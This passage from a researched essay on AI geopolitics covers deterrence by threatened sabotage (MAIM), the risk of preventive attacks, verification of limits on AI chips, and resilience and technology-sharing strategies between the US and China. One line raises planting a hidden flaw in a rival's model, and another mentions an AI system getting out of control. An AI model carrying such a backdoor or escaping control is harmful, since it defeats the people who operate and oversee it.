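Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. He gives a probability for each one, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
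2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The three probabilities are one researcher's judgements. The result would rise to 39 percent if each were ten percentage points higher and fall to 15 percent if each were ten points lower.

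Delaney believes that China would see the danger, mainly because its spies could probably follow the work of American laboratories. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence, and even with good spying, a government cannot know what the finished system will do. China might also decide not to attack because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up. The American public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, though American leaders might not want to look weak.

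The premises also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. If American leaders expect an attack and know they would back down, they may decide not to race. MAIM would then have worked without any sabotage. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to threaten sabotage, since Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have criticised MAIM, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that a government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack.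 A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. They worry most about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might start a war by mistake.

Delaney collects counterarguments to critics of MAIM, some his own and others from sources including a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that AI chips are still concentrated in fairly few places, which makes them vulnerable. A saboteur could also plant a hidden flaw in a model, or just claim to have done so, so that the model's owner would not dare to use it in weapons. Deterrence can also work without a clear threshold. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. China could also begin with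 cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

These are good arguments that sabotage could slow a project down, but weaker arguments that threatening it would be safe. NATO's ambiguity concerns single aircraft, which everyone can see on radar, whereas a government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to judge secret research that changes every week. The threshold usually proposed is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. METR's November assessment suggests that this has begun at Anthropic, and no government has publicly treated it as a reason for sabotage. Perhaps no government has noticed or believed it, or perhaps the threshold is less meaningful than it sounds.

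Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but did not end them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that MAIM would also slow AI only temporarily, but considers the delay useful because researchers could spend the time on safety. Unlike the United States and China, though, neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

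### Who would be likeliest to attack

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which AGI might give a state reason to make one. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

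Their framework has four variables, according to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders:

- how the balance of power is likely to change;
- how well different kinds of attack would work;
- how much those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Conflict here includes "excessive coercive demands" from a rival that has become stronger, so fear of having to submit can make an attack more likely. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect both to come quickly and last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up. This agrees with the eleven-year example, where peace is possible only if the change is gradual.

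The leader can face the same commitment problem when others are about to catch up. Suppose a state with AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 50 percent chance once its rival has AGI too, and the other numbers in the example stay the same. War now is worth 11 × 0.7 = 7.7 to the leader, and peace at most 1 + (10 × 0.6) = 7.0. The leader therefore gains 0.7 by attacking, while B gained only 0.3, even though each one's chance of winning falls by 30 points. This larger gain may help explain what Burdette and Demelash found. Another likely reason is that a state with AGI has better means of attack than one without it.

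Catching up protects a trailing state in the long run, but the attempt could provoke an attack shortly before it succeeds. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, has written that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres of a Chinese AGI project, even before the project succeeds, though it would have to weigh the risk of a general war. The United States considered a similar attack in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to building an atomic bomb. It sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, got no encouragement and decided not to attack. China tested its bomb in October 1964.

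Games give some idea of how officials might behave, though the players risk nothing and the designers choose the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through an AGI crisis. Players who saw an advantage in being first to AGI urged a more aggressive response. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they think they are falling behind. But the teams often reach very powerful AI at about the same time, so none of them gets the monopoly the others feared.

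Disbelief in superintelligence makes an attack less likely, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it may also leave politicians unprepared if an AI system gets out of control. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare, but the leaders who believe it are the most likely to consider an attack.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. A state can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation may not work well against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also warns that false beliefs can be as dangerous as true ones. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it has the same reason to attack whether or not it is right.

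### Verified limits on AI

An agreement that limits how powerful AI systems may become could prevent the commitment problem. The trailing state would not have to trust the leader to use overwhelming strength kindly, because the leader would never have that strength. Each side would only have to trust the other to keep to the limits, and inspectors could partly check that.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the trust dilemma, that is true only if each is confident enough that the other will comply. Some on the Chinese side are also interested in cooperation. CISS, a research centre on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that AI "is not only a competitive technology",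 because accidents and misuse in one country can quickly harm others.

Two Cold War treaties show how much arms control depends on what inspectors can see. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, so compliance was fairly easy to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Much of the programme's equipment looked like that of an ordinary pharmaceutical factory.

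AI is closer to the biological case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would need to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military systems recognisable, such as different hardware or a watermark that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. These standards would make it easier to tell what a rival was building, but would not by themselves stop anyone from building superintelligence.

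Advanced chips are easier to count than programs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a small sample of chips and check whether the training the owner declared could have produced the snapshots. If a forbidden project used 1 percent of a country's chips and left evidence on each one, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. But random sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, which smuggling already makes difficult.

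The agreement would also have to leave time to respond to cheating. Suppose a state that broke it would need a year to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors would take two months to notice. The other side would then have ten months to restart its own work or threaten sabotage. If AI were improving so fast that the cheating state needed only three months, the other side would have only one month to respond. Delaney thinks MAIM and verification could support each other, because the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to want inspections, and inspections make a surprise less likely.

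The leader would have to stop extending its lead and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they might learn secrets that would help its rival. The trailing state would have to open its own data centres and give up any plan to overtake the leader in secret. The United States and China are still far from accepting such terms. AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), but the hotline that followed concerns accidents and does not limit either country's AI.

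### Preparing to withstand the leader

A state can also make itself harder to coerce without trying to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to do this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. It would keep more choices open by concentrating on avoiding disaster whatever path AI takes. They took the idea from measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

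Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for disruption, with better cybersecurity and plans to keep essential services running when some systems fail. He argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, in which peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first.

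Mazarr's plan relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one state absolute power. METR has found that models' abilities are uneven, which fits this expectation, but the recent speed-up at Anthropic fits less well with gradual change.

Both proposals are for the United States, but a weaker state could use much of the same approach. In December 2015 hackers whom American officials later identified as Russian military officers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Threatening a blackout is much less useful if the target can restore power in hours rather than weeks. A more capable attacker might also destroy transformers, so a state would need spares as well as manual controls. A tested backup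 AI model and encryption that a leading state cannot break also make threats less useful.

This kind of resilience requires little of the leader, which only has to tolerate a neighbour that is harder to threaten. Mazarr's pledge requires more, because the leader would be promising not to attack a rival that was catching up. The leader could later break that promise, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. The pledge might still help in a crisis by making an attack harder to justify at home and abroad.

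Resilience can also undermine MAIM. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and leave their security imperfect enough for rivals to see what is happening. Someone who would rather see the United States race should harden them. In the eleven-year example, better protection for A lowers B's chance of winning now from 40 to 35 percent. This makes peace possible, but it also lets A satisfy B with 2.75 instead of 3.3. A trailing state therefore gains from its own resilience but may lose bargaining power when the leader becomes more resilient.

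### A share in the leader's AI

The leader might also make its lead less frightening by sharing what it gains. The most ambitious proposals would end the lead altogether. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues for a single shared AI programme under international oversight that every member can verify. States would work up to it through a series of easier agreements. No state would then have to fear another's monopoly, but the leader would have to give up sole control of its most valuable technology, and everyone would depend on whoever ran the programme.

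The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a more modest bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to accept inspections. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, and few have built nuclear weapons since. The nuclear powers have greatly reduced their arsenals since the Cold War, but they still have about 12,000 warheads. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal for the losers of an AI race has a similar structure. A state considering it could reasonably expect the leader to demand inspections sooner than it gives up power.

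*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them even if its AI made this easy. The paper claims only that this way of avoiding a preventive war deserves consideration, not that it is the best one. It argues that making a rival modestly more confident of U.S. restraint might be enough to keep that rival from attacking. The eleven-year example supports this, because B keeps the peace if it can be sure of 0.24 a year instead of 0.2.

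It is hard to say what would give a rival that confidence. Delaney considers having the United States write into the rules for its AI systems that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a system without this rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. Other countries would also need to check that the systems had the rule, and nobody can yet be sure that training makes a model follow a rule in every situation. A simpler reason for hope is that the leader might not want to dominate China. Even with a decisive strategic advantage, it could lose trade, resources and, if some of China's nuclear weapons had survived, perhaps a few cities in a confrontation.

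A leader can make its promises more believable by handing over things it cannot take back, such as chips or a copy of a model. Sharing these with a rival could help it catch up, so the leader would risk much less by sharing them with a small state that could never compete. Such a state might therefore get a good deal, although it would still depend on the leader for replacements and newer versions.

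A trailing state can start making itself more resilient on its own. But inspections and shared technology need the leader's agreement, and the leader has less reason to agree the further ahead it gets. The trailing state should therefore try to bargain early, while it is still close behind or has leverage, such as a secure nuclear deterrent or exports the leader cannot easily replace.
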